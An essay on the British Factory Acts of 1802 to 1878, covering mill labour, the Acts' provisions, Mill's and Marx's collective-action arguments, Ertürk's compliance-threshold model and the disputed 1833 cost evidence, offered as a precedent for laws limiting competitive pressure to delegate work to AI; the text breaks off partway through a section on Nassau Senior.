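# The British Factory Acts as a precedent for limiting competitive pressure to delegate to AI

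## The textile mills, the Factory Acts and the comparison with AI

The Factory Acts were a series of British statutes that limited working hours, set minimum ages and regulated safety, first in textile mills and later in other trades. Parliament passed the first in 1802 to protect pauper apprentices. By 1878, when Parliament consolidated the Acts into a single statute, the rules covered most of British manufacturing. Many employers opposed them and predicted the ruin of their trade. *A History of Factory Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911) describes others who would gladly have worked shorter hours but were prevented by their neighbours' competition. Firms and public bodies that now hand work to artificial intelligence may be under similar pressure, which makes the Acts a natural precedent to examine.

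### A cotton mill around 1830

Cotton mills spun raw cotton into yarn, and some also wove the yarn into cloth. One waterwheel or steam engine drove all the machines in a mill through shafts and gears, so everybody worked whenever it ran.

The early mills stood on rivers, often a long way from any town. Samuel Greg built Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire in 1784. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) says he most likely chose the site because the river was reliable. The village had about 420 inhabitants, far too few to run the mill, so Greg brought workers in, many of them children from parish workhouses. He housed, clothed and fed these apprentices but paid them no wages.

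Steam gradually made mills less dependent on rivers. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, records a steam-powered cotton mill in Nottinghamshire in 1785 but judges that water power was more economical for the first quarter of the nineteenth century. By 1830 an owner could build in a town, close to coal and customers, and hire local children. These "free" children lived at home, so he paid only their wages.

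In 1825 an anonymous investigator reported that the usual day at mills in and around Manchester ran from six in the morning to eight at night, with half an hour for breakfast and up to an hour for dinner. That left about twelve and a half hours of work. Children got less rest, because on three or four days a week they stayed in during meals to clean the machines and ate as they worked. In Bradford, where the mills spun wool and no Act yet applied, children worked thirteen hours a day with a single half-hour break.

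Adult men were a minority of the workforce. *Child Labor and the Division of Labor* (Galbi, 1994) cites an 1835 survey of 982 cotton mills in which 43% of the workers were under 18. According to the economic historian Carolyn Tuttle, children under 13 made up roughly 10 to 20% of the workforce in cotton, wool, flax and silk mills in 1833. Hutchins and Harrison reprint factory inspectors' figures showing that by 1838 only 23% of textile workers were men over 18, while 55% were women and girls over 13.

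Adults and children worked in teams. On the spinning mule, a large machine with a moving carriage, a spinner had several "piecers" who joined broken threads, while the smallest children swept up waste cotton from underneath. Because the adults relied on this work, a mill could hardly send its children home and carry on as before. The spinner often hired and paid the piecers himself. In seventy Lancashire mills that a royal commission surveyed in 1833, operatives (the period's word for factory workers) employed about half of the workers under eighteen. Long hours for children therefore suited some operatives as well as the mill owners.

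Textile mills employed children partly because their wages were low. Tuttle adds that managers found them obedient and unlikely to form unions, that machines had reduced many jobs to one simple step, and that some scholars think small, nimble workers suited machinery built low to the ground. Poor families needed the money, and no law required them to send their children to school instead.

A less obvious reason was training. When the 1833 commission asked cotton-mill managers to compare workers who had started "from infancy" with those who came later, 84% of the managers who gave an opinion preferred the early starters. Managers had an interest in defending the practice, so their answers alone are weak evidence. But Galbi also looked at the contracts of families who moved north to the mills, and found that their children's wages rose by 9 to 12% for each of the first two years of experience,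 after allowing for age, so employers were paying for skill. About half the workers in a sample of Manchester and Stockport mills in 1818 and 1819 had started before they were ten, and fewer than 8% had started at twenty-one or older.

### The Acts from 1802 to 1878

The table lists ten stages of the law, drawn mostly from Hutchins and Harrison. The hours exclude meals. In the Acts from 1833 onwards, a "young person" is a worker aged 13 to 17.

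| Act | Trades covered | Minimum age | Limits on hours | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Cotton and woollen mills; hours rules for apprentices only | None | Apprentices: 12 a day, with an end to night work by June 1804 | Two visitors chosen by local justices, one of them a clergyman; fines of £2 to £5 |
| 1819 | Cotton mills | 9 | Under 16: 12 a day | Local justices |
| 1833 | Cotton, wool, flax, hemp and silk mills; not lace | 9, except in silk | Under 13: 9 a day and 48 a week (10 a day in silk). Young persons: 12 a day and 69 a week, no night work | Four salaried inspectors with a right of entry |
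| 1844 | Same textile mills | 8 | Under 13: 6½ a day with 3 hours of school, or 10 on alternate days. Young persons and all women: 12 a day | Inspectors and sub-inspectors; approved surgeons to certify age; registers of young workers |
| 1847 | Same textile mills | 8 | Young persons and women: 11 a day at first, 10 from May 1848 | As in 1844 |
| 1850 | Same textile mills | 8 | Young persons and women: 10½ on weekdays, between 6 and 6 or 7 and 7; Saturday work ends at 2 p.m. | Inspectors, with fixed starting and stopping times to check |
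| 1853 | Same textile mills | 8 | Children: 6½ as before, but only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. | As in 1850 |
| 1867 (two Acts) | Ironworks, glass, paper, tobacco, printing and any factory with 50 or more workers; smaller workshops under the second Act | 8 | Factories: textile hours with many exceptions. Workshops: 10½ for young persons and women, at any time between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. | Inspectors for factories; local authorities for workshops until 1871, then inspectors |
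| 1874 | Textile mills | 9, then 10 after a year | Young persons and women: 10 on weekdays, within a 12-hour period | Inspectors |
| 1878 | Factories and workshops generally | 10 | Textile mills: 10. Other factories and ordinary workshops: 10½. Looser rules for workshops staffed only by women or by one family | Inspectors |

UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* gives the children's limit as eight hours a day, which is the average over a six-day week of 48 hours. The table gives nine hours because that was the most a child could work on any single day. The limit was phased in, and covered all children under 13 only from 1836. Two further Acts, of 1825 and 1831, adjusted the rules for cotton mills, and the second extended the twelve-hour day to everyone under eighteen.

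The first Act was modest. Sir Robert Peel, the cotton manufacturer who proposed it, said he knew his own factories were badly managed and had no time to fix them himself. Parliament raised little objection because the state was already responsible for pauper children. In 1815 Robert Owen, who ran the New Lanark mills, proposed a more ambitious bill. It covered all the main textiles, limited everyone under eighteen to ten and a half hours a day and provided for paid inspectors. The Act that Parliament passed in 1819 covered only cotton, allowed a twelve-hour day and left enforcement to the local justices, who had already failed at it. Parliament did not extend the rules to the other main textiles or create paid inspectors until 1833, and it did not introduce the shorter day for young persons until 1847.

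Parliament sometimes loosened one protection while tightening another. The 1844 Act lowered the minimum age from nine to eight, but it also cut the usual factory day for children to six and a half hours and required fences around dangerous machinery. UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation* calls it in effect Britain's first health and safety law. Some owners soon evaded the ten-hour day of 1847 with the relay system, staggered shifts that kept a mill running long hours and hid who had worked over the limit. Parliament closed that gap for women and young persons in 1850, but added two hours to their working week.

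Apart from the 1802 Act, which covered apprentices, some of them adults, no Act in the table set hours for adult men. This matters less than it might seem, because from 1844 the hours limits covered everyone in a textile mill except men over eighteen. The workers covered made up about 77% of the workforce on the 1838 figures, and the men depended on them to keep the machines going. Both supporters and opponents of the Acts understood this.

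The ten-hours movement was the campaign behind the factory laws of the 1830s and 1840s. Its local branches, the short-time committees, brought together mill workers, sympathetic clergymen and landowners, and a few manufacturers. Richard Oastler, a Tory churchman, stirred up support in Yorkshire from 1830 with furious newspaper letters about what he called Yorkshire slavery. Michael Sadler, a Tory member of Parliament, introduced a Ten Hours Bill in 1831 and chaired the committee that heard evidence on it. When Sadler lost his seat, Lord Ashley, another Tory and from 1851 the Earl of Shaftesbury, took over as the movement's leader in Parliament. John Fielden, a Radical member who owned cotton mills, carried the Ten Hours Act through the Commons in 1847.

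Leonard Horner was one of the early factory inspectors and for years had the difficult job of enforcing the law in the Manchester district. The economist Nassau Senior opposed a ten-hour day, arguing that a mill earned its whole net profit in the last hour.

### What it means to delegate to AI

AI delegation means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person used to handle. Researchers who study AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work on someone's behalf, define delegation in slightly different ways. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it as a transfer of the authority to execute tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability, and normally excludes tasks simple enough for an ordinary software routine.

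For lawmakers, the useful distinction is between doing the work and making the decision. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents, found that participants judged how much work an AI should carry out separately from who should hold authority over consequential decisions. An insurance company, for example, could have an AI system read each claim and draft an assessment while a clerk decides whether to pay, or it could let the system decide. A law could allow the first arrangement and forbid the second.

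The study concerns preferences, but an insurer whose rivals settle claims in seconds may not be free to act on its preferences. The line between work and decision is also less clear than the example suggests. *Babysitting AI Agents* points out that agents interpret vague instructions and so have more discretion than older automated systems, which followed fixed procedures. An employer who means to delegate only the work will usually delegate some small decisions with it.

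A law could limit the use of AI, its development, or both. A limit on use restricts which tasks or decisions an employer or a public office may give to AI, however capable the available systems are. A limit on development restricts the making of stronger systems, for example by capping the computing power that a company may use to train one. Limits on use would bind an enormous number of firms and offices, while limits on development would bind mainly the few companies able to build the most advanced models. A laboratory could go on building ever stronger systems if the law limited only use, and limiting only development would still allow a firm to dismiss its clerks and let existing systems decide everything.

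The Factory Acts limited how mills could use machinery. Parliament restricted the hours a mill could keep a child or a woman at a machine and required fences around the dangerous parts, but it left engineers free to build faster machines, which they did. A government inquiry in 1873 found that since 1847 the machinery had sped up and each operative was tending more of it. The Acts are therefore fairly direct evidence about rules on who may do what work, but much weaker evidence about whether a state can hold back a technology.

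### The question

The strongest claim for the Acts came from the social reformer Sidney Webb, who wrote the preface to the history by Hutchins and Harrison. Webb argued that by 1910, law and collective agreements had stopped cotton-spinning firms from competing by worsening conditions, so they could compete only by becoming more efficient. Lancashire's mills, he said, still led the world. Webb was campaigning for more such laws, so he was not a neutral judge. He also conceded that the benefit did not extend to trades the rules didn't reach. In the London clothing trades, which had almost no effective regulation, he found conditions close to those of the Lancashire mills in 1802.

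Still, if Webb was even roughly right, the law removed a pressure that no single firm could resist. That would matter to anyone worried about gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI takes over their part in them. But the ten-hour day came 45 years after the first Act, and many conditions had to be met first. Which of them made the result possible, and how many are met now for AI?

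## Why one mill owner could not shorten hours alone

Suppose the owner of a cotton mill in the 1830s thought his workers' hours were too long and decided to stop the engine two hours early. He would use less cotton and coal, and he could cut wages in proportion, but the building and machines would cost him as much as before.

In November 1862, when the American Civil War had cut off most of Lancashire's cotton, a spinning manufacturer told *The Times* that his idle mill, which employed 800 people at full work, still cost him about £6,000 a year, including £2,450 in rent. Karl Marx copied the figures into his economic notes, part of which editors have printed as *Relative Surplus Value (continued)*.

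If such a mill runs 300 days a year, a twelve-hour day spreads the £6,000 over 3,600 hours, or about £1.67 an hour. A ten-hour day spreads it over only 3,000 hours, or £2 an hour. If the price of yarn just covers the costs of a mill that runs for twelve hours, an owner who stops after ten loses about £1,000 a year.

A mill owner who shortens hours alone can't recover the lost income by charging more, because yarn of a given fineness is much the same whoever spins it, and his customers can buy from hundreds of other mills. He can't bear the loss for long either, because rivals who keep their engines running can afford newer machines and lower prices. Eventually he lengthens the day again or sells the mill to somebody who will. This competitive pressure, the threat of losing sales, profit or the whole business to rivals, affects kind and harsh owners alike.

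A law changes the arithmetic because it binds all the mills at once. The whole trade makes less yarn, the price tends to rise, and customers bear part of the cost. In May 1836 an opponent of a ten-hours bill told the Commons, according to Hansard's *House Of Commons*, that taking away a sixth of the trade's labour would be like taxing raw cotton at twopence a pound. He meant this as an objection. But a mill can survive a tax that all its rivals pay much more easily than one it pays alone. (Foreign rivals would not pay it, which is a separate difficulty.)

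When cotton became expensive, Blackburn's manufacturers agreed among themselves to run short hours for a fixed period, which ended around November 1871. According to Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, the wealthier firms, which both spun yarn and wove cloth, used the drop in output to expand at the expense of the small employers. The small employers then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised to help pay for the campaign. Marx added this story in a later edition without giving a source, and it suited his argument very well. If he was right, though, at least some employers came round to the idea of a law after a voluntary agreement had hurt them.

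### Mill, Marx and the Staffordshire potters

In January 1832 the *Examiner*, a London weekly, received a paper from a committee of flax spinners in Dundee who wanted a legal limit on young people's hours. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, then a 25-year-old journalist, wrote the leading article about it, which appears in his collected *Newspaper Writings*.

John Stuart Mill thought there were many cases in which everybody would gain if everybody followed a rule, but no individual would gain by following it "unless he has some security that all others will do so too". He thought only the legislature could supply that security. He compared the problem to theft: nobody would benefit if everyone stole, but when most people refrain, their restraint makes stealing profitable. Such cases limited his agreement with the standard objection to factory laws, which was that people judge their own interests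 better than a government can.

Mill was writing about working families in this passage, and he expected employers to lose. He argued that fewer workers would mean higher wages, paid out of profits, and he thought this a good thing. Later writers, however, have applied the passage to the mill owners. Ertürk (2019), in *Class Agency under Conditions of Self-Enforcement*, quotes it as an early recognition that employers needed a collective remedy.

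Mill returned to the subject in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). In Book V, chapter XI, he supposed that factory workers could earn nearly as much in nine hours as in ten if they all stopped at nine. A man who stopped at nine while the others worked ten would lose his job, or at least a tenth of his wages. Once nearly everyone stopped at nine, a man who worked ten would get the higher hourly pay and an extra hour's wages. The reward for breaking the rule therefore grows as more people keep it. Mill did not mind a few exceptions and would have preferred a custom to a law, but he expected so many people to work the extra hour that the custom would collapse. He used the example to show that people who all agree about their interest may still need a law to act on it, and said he was not recommending a nine-hour law.

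Marx made the corresponding argument about employers. Overwork ruined the health of a workforce on which every mill relied. But a single owner could replace his worn-out workers with others from the countryside, and if he did not overwork them, most of the benefit would go to other people. Marx compared the owners to speculators in a stock swindle, who all know a crash must come and hope it will fall on a neighbour. He thought the good or ill will of any one owner made little difference, because competition imposed "external coercive laws" on them all.

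His best evidence was a petition from employers. Early in 1863, 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked the government for legislation on child labour. About 11,000 children and young persons worked in the potteries, and 4,500 of them were between eight and twelve. Small boys turned the potters' wheels all day or ran with moulds of wet clay into drying rooms heated to 120 degrees Fahrenheit or more. The firms said they deplored this but could not prevent it by "any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers". H. A. Bruce, the minister who brought in the resulting bill in June 1864, explained to the Commons that only some of the employers would ever consent to such an agreement. UK Parliament's *Bill 55 second reading* records that he thought this was perhaps the first time that masters had begun a campaign to protect workers from long hours.

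The magazine Once a Week, which reported the petition in September 1863, put the number of potteries in the district at 180. The 26 signatories were only about one in seven of these firms, though they were among the largest and so had more than a seventh of the trade.

The signatories also had a problem with their own workmen. The children worked under adult potters, who often took Monday and Tuesday off and made up the time with very long days at the end of the week. *Once a Week* reported that the firms could not control these men, who threatened to leave if steam power took their children's jobs. Government commissioners likewise found masters afraid of causing a "tumult" and delaying their orders. A law would therefore have helped the firms against their workmen as well as their competitors, and it is unclear from the petition which they cared about more.

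Manufacturers who wanted a law did not necessarily want Bruce's bill, which would have let children start at eight and divide their time between work and school. Members who spoke for the district said that the manufacturers would rather keep children out until ten, as the law on mines generally did. One of the manufacturers, Alderman Copeland, suggested a limit of seven and a half hours a day from that age. Still, none of them asked Parliament to leave the trade alone. Charles Adderley, another Staffordshire member, described the Factory Act as "a protection of the good manufacturer against the bad".

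### A model of the trap

Economists would call the mill owners' position a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would do better if all held back. Ertürk, an economist at the University of Utah, builds a model of the Factory Acts on it. Take two mill owners, each of whom can comply with a limit on hours or defy it. An owner's profit is

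- *a* if he defies the limit while his rival complies,
- *b* if both comply,
- *c* if both defy it,
- *d* if he complies while his rival defies it.

Ertürk assumes that *a* > *b* > *c* > *d*. An owner therefore earns more by defying the limit, whether the rival complies (*a* rather than *b*) or defies it too (*c* rather than *d*). So both owners defy it and earn *c*, although both would earn more (*b*) if they both complied.

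A penalty can change this. Suppose an owner who defies the limit while others comply suffers a sanction *t* with probability δ (delta). On average he earns *a* − δ*t*. If that is less than *b*, he does better to comply, as long as enough other owners comply too. Ertürk calls the number needed *n**. Dividing it by the total number of firms gives the compliance threshold, which is the share of firms that must already obey a rule before the next firm does better by obeying it.

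The numbers in this example are invented. Let *x* be the share of mills that comply, from 0 to 1, and let *P* be the expected penalty δ*t*. The payoff from complying is 2 + 6*x*, which rises with *x* because fewer rivals undercut a law-abiding mill. The payoff from defying is 4 + (6 − *P*)*x*. In Ertürk's terms, *a* is 10, *b* is 8, *c* is 4 and *d* is 2. With no penalty, the payoff from defying is 2 higher than from complying, however many mills comply.

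The two choices have equal payoffs when 2 + 6*x* = 4 + (6 − *P*)*x*. Cancelling 6*x* from both sides leaves *Px* = 2, so the threshold is *x** = 2/*P*.

Suppose the sanction would cost an owner 16. If he has a one in four chance of being sanctioned, *P* is 4 and the threshold is half the mills. If the chance is one in two, *P* is 8 and the threshold falls to a quarter. If it is one in ten, *P* is only 1.6 and the threshold would be 125% of the mills, which is impossible. Whenever *P* is below 2, an owner gains by defying even if every other mill complies.

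| Share of mills complying | Profit from complying | Profit from defying, *P* = 1.6 | Profit from defying, *P* = 4 | Profit from defying, *P* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 25% | 3.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 6.2 | 5 | 3 |
| 75% | 6.5 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 8 | 8.4 | 6 | 2 |

When *P* is 4, a trade in which 40% of the mills comply will return to general defiance. The payoff is 4.4 for complying and 4.8 for defying, so compliers drop out, and each departure makes complying less attractive to the rest. At 60%, the payoff is 5.6 for complying and 5.2 for defying, so the remaining mills begin to comply. If *P* rises to 8, the trade at 40% also moves towards full compliance, with the same owners and machines.

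The threshold exists only because the expected penalty, *Px*, grows with the share of mills that comply. If the penalty an owner expected didn't depend on what his rivals did, every owner would comply when it was more than 2 and none would when it was less. Ertürk doesn't defend this feature at length, but it is plausible. Magistrates can single out a lone offender much more easily than they can punish a whole trade, and his law-abiding rivals have a reason to report him. Marx records that before 1844 some manufacturers who had obeyed the Act of 1833 sent Parliament a great many complaints about competitors who broke it.

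#### Whether organised workers raised the penalty

Marx noted that Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 without voting a penny to enforce them. The magistrates who heard the cases were often mill owners themselves. In the model, this means δ was tiny, *P* was below 2 or not far above it, and almost everyone defied the law.

Ertürk's main claim is that organised workers changed this while the state was still weak. Once operatives could act together, an owner who broke the law had to fear their retaliation as well as the inspector and the magistrate. The sanction became heavier and more likely, so *P* rose and the threshold fell. Ertürk adds that a badly enforced Act could still help by giving workers a common demand to organise around. The published version, *Collective action, opportunism, and class agency under ineffective state enforcement* (Ertürk, 2020), keeps the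 claim. On this account, the owners needed a strong opponent without realising it, because only the threat from workers let each owner trust the others to comply.

Workers also had a threshold to reach before they could put pressure on owners. Joining a union benefited them only after enough others had joined, and the first few members bore most of the burden and risk. That could explain why the pressure took so long to build.

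The evidence for Ertürk's claim is thin. He shows how the Acts could have become self-enforcing, but he doesn't measure how compliance varied with union strength. He relies on Marx's remark that the shorter day triumphed first in the big modern industries, where workers were better organised, and on work by the economist Howard Marvel, who found that small, backward and rural producers resisted most fiercely. Both patterns fit the model, but they would also appear if unions had done nothing and large modern mills found the limits cheaper to obey. The state also employed paid inspectors from 1833, so the official part of *P* was rising at about the same time.

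Workers did not always want the law enforced. Bruce admitted that many of the potteries' workmen had petitioned against his bill, and noted that these men employed the boys themselves. In cotton, too, many spinners hired their own piecers. An owner in such a trade who broke the rules on children's hours might expect his operatives to help him rather than strike. Ertürk's argument works better for limits on the adults' own working day.

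#### Whether the owners would have gained

Ertürk ranks the payoff *b* above *c*, which assumes that the owners as a group historically did better with short hours than with long ones. If they did not, they faced no dilemma. Their interests simply conflicted with their workers', and a law shortening hours would take money from them. Mill saw it that way in 1832, and it would explain why so many cotton masters fought the Acts.

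Marx and Ertürk would answer that overwork was using up the supply of healthy labour. But for decades people kept arriving from the countryside, so an owner might retire before any shortage affected him. Marx reports that around 1860 Lancashire manufacturers were so short of workers that they sent a delegation to London to ask for workhouse children. This happened during an exceptional boom, well after the ten-hour law, so it is weak evidence of what owners stood to lose in the 1830s.

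But owners could care about more than money. The 26 pottery firms apparently preferred a rule for everybody to no rule at all, whether for profit, for conscience or for an easier time with their workmen, so for them *b* was greater than *c*. The same was true of some cotton owners but not others, a difference Ertürk's model leaves out because it treats all owners as alike.

### The trap among families

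Workers, as well as owners, could lose by shortening their hours alone. Moos (2017), in *The Political Economy of State Regulation*, argues that the industrial labour market had two coordination problems, one among firms and one among workers.

Mill had described the workers' problem in his *Examiner* article. Suppose a father earns 12 shillings a week and his wife and children earn another 8. (These sums are invented to illustrate Mill's argument.) If every family kept its wives and young children out of the mills, labour would be scarcer, and Mill expected the father's wage to rise until he earned the whole 20 shillings. Any family could then earn more by sending the others back to work, because it would have the father's 20 shillings plus their pay at the new, higher rates. Poor or selfish families would do so first. As more followed, wages would sink back towards 12 and 8, and a family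 that still kept its children at home would have to live on 12. Everyone would then send their children back to the mill, as Mill put it, "in order to live".

He was too confident that employers would pay the same total wages to fewer people. They might instead have closed mills or bought machines that needed fewer workers. The Dundee spinners were more cautious and said they would accept lower earnings if the law required it. But the trap exists even without full compensation, as long as families would have preferred somewhat less money and more time for their children, and no family could afford to make that choice alone. Training made the choice harder still, because mills paid more for children with a few years' experience, and parents who waited until thirteen to send their child to work put that child behind the neighbours' children.

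Moos argues that the market did not correct itself because the wage bargain left out unpaid work at home, such as cooking, washing, nursing the sick and bringing up the next generation of workers. When a mother worked twelve hours in a mill, much of that work went undone, and neither the mill's accounts nor her wages covered the loss. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the decision maker. The damage appeared later, when adults were sick and children weak, and it fell on their families and on every employer who might have hired them.

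Moos (2021), in *The political economy of state regulation*, lists three dangers that followed from this: the declining health of the working class, the upsetting of established relations between men and women, and political agitation among the working and middle classes. The second makes the theory less comforting than a simple story about cooperation, because Moos holds that the Acts steadied both the economy and family life while keeping women subordinate. Mill came to object on similar grounds. In 1832 he had wanted eventually to ban all women from factories, but by the time of the *Principles* he thought it wrong to class women with children, and saw limits on their factory work as closing off one of their few routes to independence.

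The two traps also reinforced each other. An owner who turned away children under ten risked losing their parents to a mill that would hire the whole family, and parents who wanted shorter hours for a child had to find a mill that offered them. A law covering every mill in a trade bound both owners and parents at the same time.

### New Lanark as a test

Robert Owen took over the New Lanark cotton mills in Scotland in 1800 and cut the working day there. He stayed in business, although the arithmetic suggests he should have failed. The Peel Web, a history site, gives his standard day as twelve hours, including an hour and a half for meals, which left about ten and a half hours of work.

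Owen told a parliamentary committee in 1816 that he had made his reforms partly out of humanity and partly for efficiency. He did not think they had raised his costs or lowered the income of his workers' families, according to the Open University's *The factory reform movement*. *The Industrial Revolution* reports that he shortened hours for a time without loss, and that when he lengthened them again, output did not rise in proportion. People took more care and wasted less in the shorter day.

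Owen's observation challenges the calculation about the ten-hour mill, which assumed that a mill makes yarn in proportion to the hours it runs. If workers could make eleven hours' worth of yarn in ten, an owner who paid by the piece would lose about £500 a year rather than £1,000, and he would lose nothing if they could make twelve hours' worth. The Peel Web reprints similar testimony from a manufacturer who, in the 1820s, had asked about thirty young women in his Manchester warehouse to work twelve hours instead of eleven. They got hardly any more done, and when he tried thirteen hours, they got less done than before. The result may not carry over to a spinning room, where an engine sets the pace, but tired people make mistakes in both places.

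Other owners knew about New Lanark, since thousands of visitors went there, but they did not copy it. They may have been wrong about their own interests, in which case they were misinformed more than trapped, and a law would have helped them by forcing them to discover their mistake. Alternatively, New Lanark may have been a special case.

Owen's success with a shorter day probably depended on advantages that an average mill lacked. *The Industrial Revolution* attributes the mills' success to his ability as a businessman. He had also installed new machinery in 1803 and 1804, so nobody can say how much of the result came from the shorter day. The Royal Collection Trust's *An Address delivered on the first of January 1816 at New Lanark* describes a large factory beside the Falls of Clyde, with cheap power and its own workers' housing. Owen himself is also the main source for the account of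 his success.

Even so, Owen came close to losing the mills because of his partners, not his competitors. Several of the Manchester investors pulled out because he was paying older children higher wages and spending money on welfare they thought unnecessary. A second group pressed for his dismissal in 1812, possibly for similar reasons, according to the Open University's *Owen at New Lanark 1800–c.1812*. He held on because he owned a large part of the business and was the only one who knew how to run it, and he looked for partners who sympathised with reform. A salaried manager with the same opinions would probably have lost his job while the mill was still making money. Investors could end a mill's short hours because they expected a better return without them, even if the mill was surviving its competition.

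The potteries also suggest that competition left owners some freedom to set their own hours. Bruce told the Commons that children worked eleven or twelve hours under the best masters and sometimes thirteen or fourteen under the worst. Both sorts of firm sold the same kind of goods and stayed in business. But potters relied much more on handwork than cotton spinners did, so a pottery that closed early had less money tied up in idle machinery.

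Some of the other mill masters who gave evidence in 1816 said that a law was unnecessary because mills were already doing what Owen proposed. If that was true, the law would have cost them very little, and it is hard to see why they opposed it.

Competitive pressure was probably strongest where a mill had heavy fixed costs, thin profits and machinery that set the pace of work, since its owner could expect little extra output from rested workers. A small mill on an unreliable stream was even worse off, because it needed long days to make up for days lost to drought. The owners of such mills were the least able to shorten hours alone, yet Marvel found the strongest opposition to a legal limit among small rural producers. A uniform limit would have stopped their rivals from running longer than they did, but it would also have taken away the extra hours that kept them in business against bigger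 and better-equipped mills.

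## How evidence about health, costs and profits was gathered and disputed

The owner in the earlier example lost £1,000 a year by stopping his engine two hours early, because £6,000 of his costs stayed the same. With half the fixed costs, he would have lost half as much. Members of Parliament could not tell which level of fixed costs was typical, because mills' account books were private. Senior, in *Letters on the Factory Act*, an 1837 pamphlet against the ten-hour day, admitted that scarcely any manufacturer knew his neighbour's profits or could state his own accurately.

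The effects of long hours on children were easier to see, although people argued about them just as fiercely. Parliament looked into those first.

### Sadler's committee and the royal commission

Michael Sadler's Select Committee considered his own Ten Hours Bill in 1832. It heard evidence in public, much of it from mill workers who described exhausted and beaten children, and some from doctors. No witness testified under oath, and the session ended before the mill owners had put their case. The owners protested that Sadler had condemned them without hearing them, and some of their supporters accused the short-time committees of choosing and coaching the witnesses.

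Senior wrote that the mule spinners wanted a ten-hour day for themselves but knew that Parliament would not legislate for grown men. He claimed that they therefore "got up" a false picture of ill-treated children, hoping that a limit on working hours for everyone under eighteen would stop their own machines as well.

People with a motive to exaggerate may still be telling the truth, and Senior's own check on the children's health was weak. He went to a Manchester Sunday school, had about 300 girls stand up in groups by job, and saw no difference between those who worked in factories and those who did not. Any girl whom the work had made seriously ill would probably have been at home, where he could not see her. His argument about the towns was better. Manchester operatives looked thinner and paler than those in country mills, and he blamed the cellars they lived in and their undrained streets.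 The Sunday school comparison was at least an attempt to separate the effects of bad housing from those of the work.

The owners wanted a second inquiry and got one in 1833, the Factories Inquiry Commission. In *Accounting and social conflict*, Toms and Shepherd (2017) compare what mill owners told Parliament with what they wrote in their private ledgers, and think that leading opponents of regulation engineered the commission. It sent teams to take evidence in the manufacturing districts. The commissioners made some of Sadler's working witnesses testify again, this time on oath, but they let mill owners send in written statements prepared in their own counting houses, which could leave out relevant facts even if sworn.

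The short-time committees boycotted the inquiry, which a hostile magazine called a "Commission for the perpetuation of infanticide". They distrusted its Whig commissioners and expected them to excuse the owners and blame the operatives.

The commission, however, largely agreed with Sadler about the children. Doctors travelled with its teams, and Leonard Horner, who had been one of the commissioners, wrote in 1837 that the inquiry had proved "beyond dispute" that many children worked too long to grow up healthy or get an education. Horner was vouching for his own work, but the owners had wanted the inquiry and the workers had boycotted it, so it was unlikely to exaggerate the harm.

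Horner did not think this justified a shorter day for anyone over thirteen, since he regarded older workers as free agents. Even for the children, he considered physical harm a trifling reason to interfere compared with their lack of moral training. The argument over a separate proposal, a ten-hour day for the whole mill, was largely about money, and on that subject the commission depended on the owners.

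### What the owners disclosed in 1833

Robert Hyde Greg, whose father had built Quarry Bank Mill, gave the commission figures for the year ending in September 1832. Leaving out raw cotton, he put the cost of making 880,000 lb of yarn at £13,401, or about 3.65 pence per lb (at 240 pence to the pound sterling). Under a ten-hours law, he said, output would fall to 727,000 lb but costs would fall only to £12,730, raising the cost per lb to 4.20 pence. He said the difference of 0.55 pence was "equal to a good profit".

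On these figures output drops by 17% but spending by only 5%, which is possible only if about 71% of the spending is fixed. Greg's costs other than wages were £6,510, less than half of the total, so he must have treated much of the wage bill as fixed too. Holland Hoole, a Manchester owner who also opposed the bill, counted as fixed costs only rent, local rates, insurance and fixed salaries, which came to 1.25 pence out of 5.5, or 23%. He still predicted that operatives across the industry would lose at least £1 million a year in wages and that foreign competitors would take over 40 million lb of lost output.

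Toms and Shepherd examined the Greg family's papers. Greg had told the commission that he wrote off 5% of the value of his buildings, waterwheel and engine each year and 10% of his smaller machinery. The surviving partnership accounts, which run to March 1831, contain no such charge, but they do contain large deductions for rent and interest. The partners set these amounts and paid them into their own capital accounts, so a mill could record a loss while its owners collected an income from it.

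Edward Tufnell, who led one of the commission's two Lancashire teams, published the accounts of an unnamed business as evidence of low profits across the trade. Toms and Shepherd found that its figures for 1829 to 1831 match the private ledgers of Quarry Bank exactly. From 1829 to 1833 that mill lost an average of 2.3% a year on its capital. Tufnell did not report on the same family's mills at Caton, Lancaster and Bury, which earned 6.0%, 8.3% and 8.8%.

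Toms and Shepherd call this collusion. The match proves that Greg shared his books and that Tufnell used them without naming him, but not that Tufnell knew how much better the other mills were doing. Either way, Tufnell drew a conclusion about a whole industry from one of its worst performers. The commission's summary report also relied on Greg's calculation of how a shorter day would reduce wages.

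John Welsford Cowell, who led the other Lancashire team, was much less trusting. He questioned Hoole, the manufacturer John Pooley and one of the Ashworth brothers, who owned cotton mills near Bolton, about their accounts. He then surveyed costs, output and profits in Lancashire and abroad, using data he collected independently of the owners' lobby. He found that producing a given quantity of yarn cost considerably more abroad than in Britain.

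Cowell's result mattered because opponents of the bill kept pointing to cheap foreign labour. Low wages give a mill an advantage only if its workers produce nearly as much. If a foreign spinner earns half as much as a Lancashire spinner but makes only a third as much yarn, his yarn costs 50% more in wages. The result suggested that British mills had some room to absorb a rise in costs, though it could not show how long their lead in productivity would last.

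The drafters of the 1833 Act ignored Cowell. Toms and Shepherd partly blame the boycott, which left him to challenge the owners without support from the ten-hours movement. His findings still reached the public through a digest in the *Mechanics' Magazine* in 1834 and through newspapers that favoured the movement. He had also pointed out that a mill making less yarn ties up less working capital in cotton and wages and so pays less interest, a point that became important later.

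### Senior's last hour

Nassau Senior overlooked this point four years later. In the spring of 1837 he toured the cotton district, talked to Edmund Ashworth and other mill owners, and reported to the President of the Board of Trade in the letters that became his pamphlet. Ashworth told him that a labourer who puts down his spade leaves eighteen pence worth of capital idle, while an operative who leaves the mill leaves £100 worth idle.

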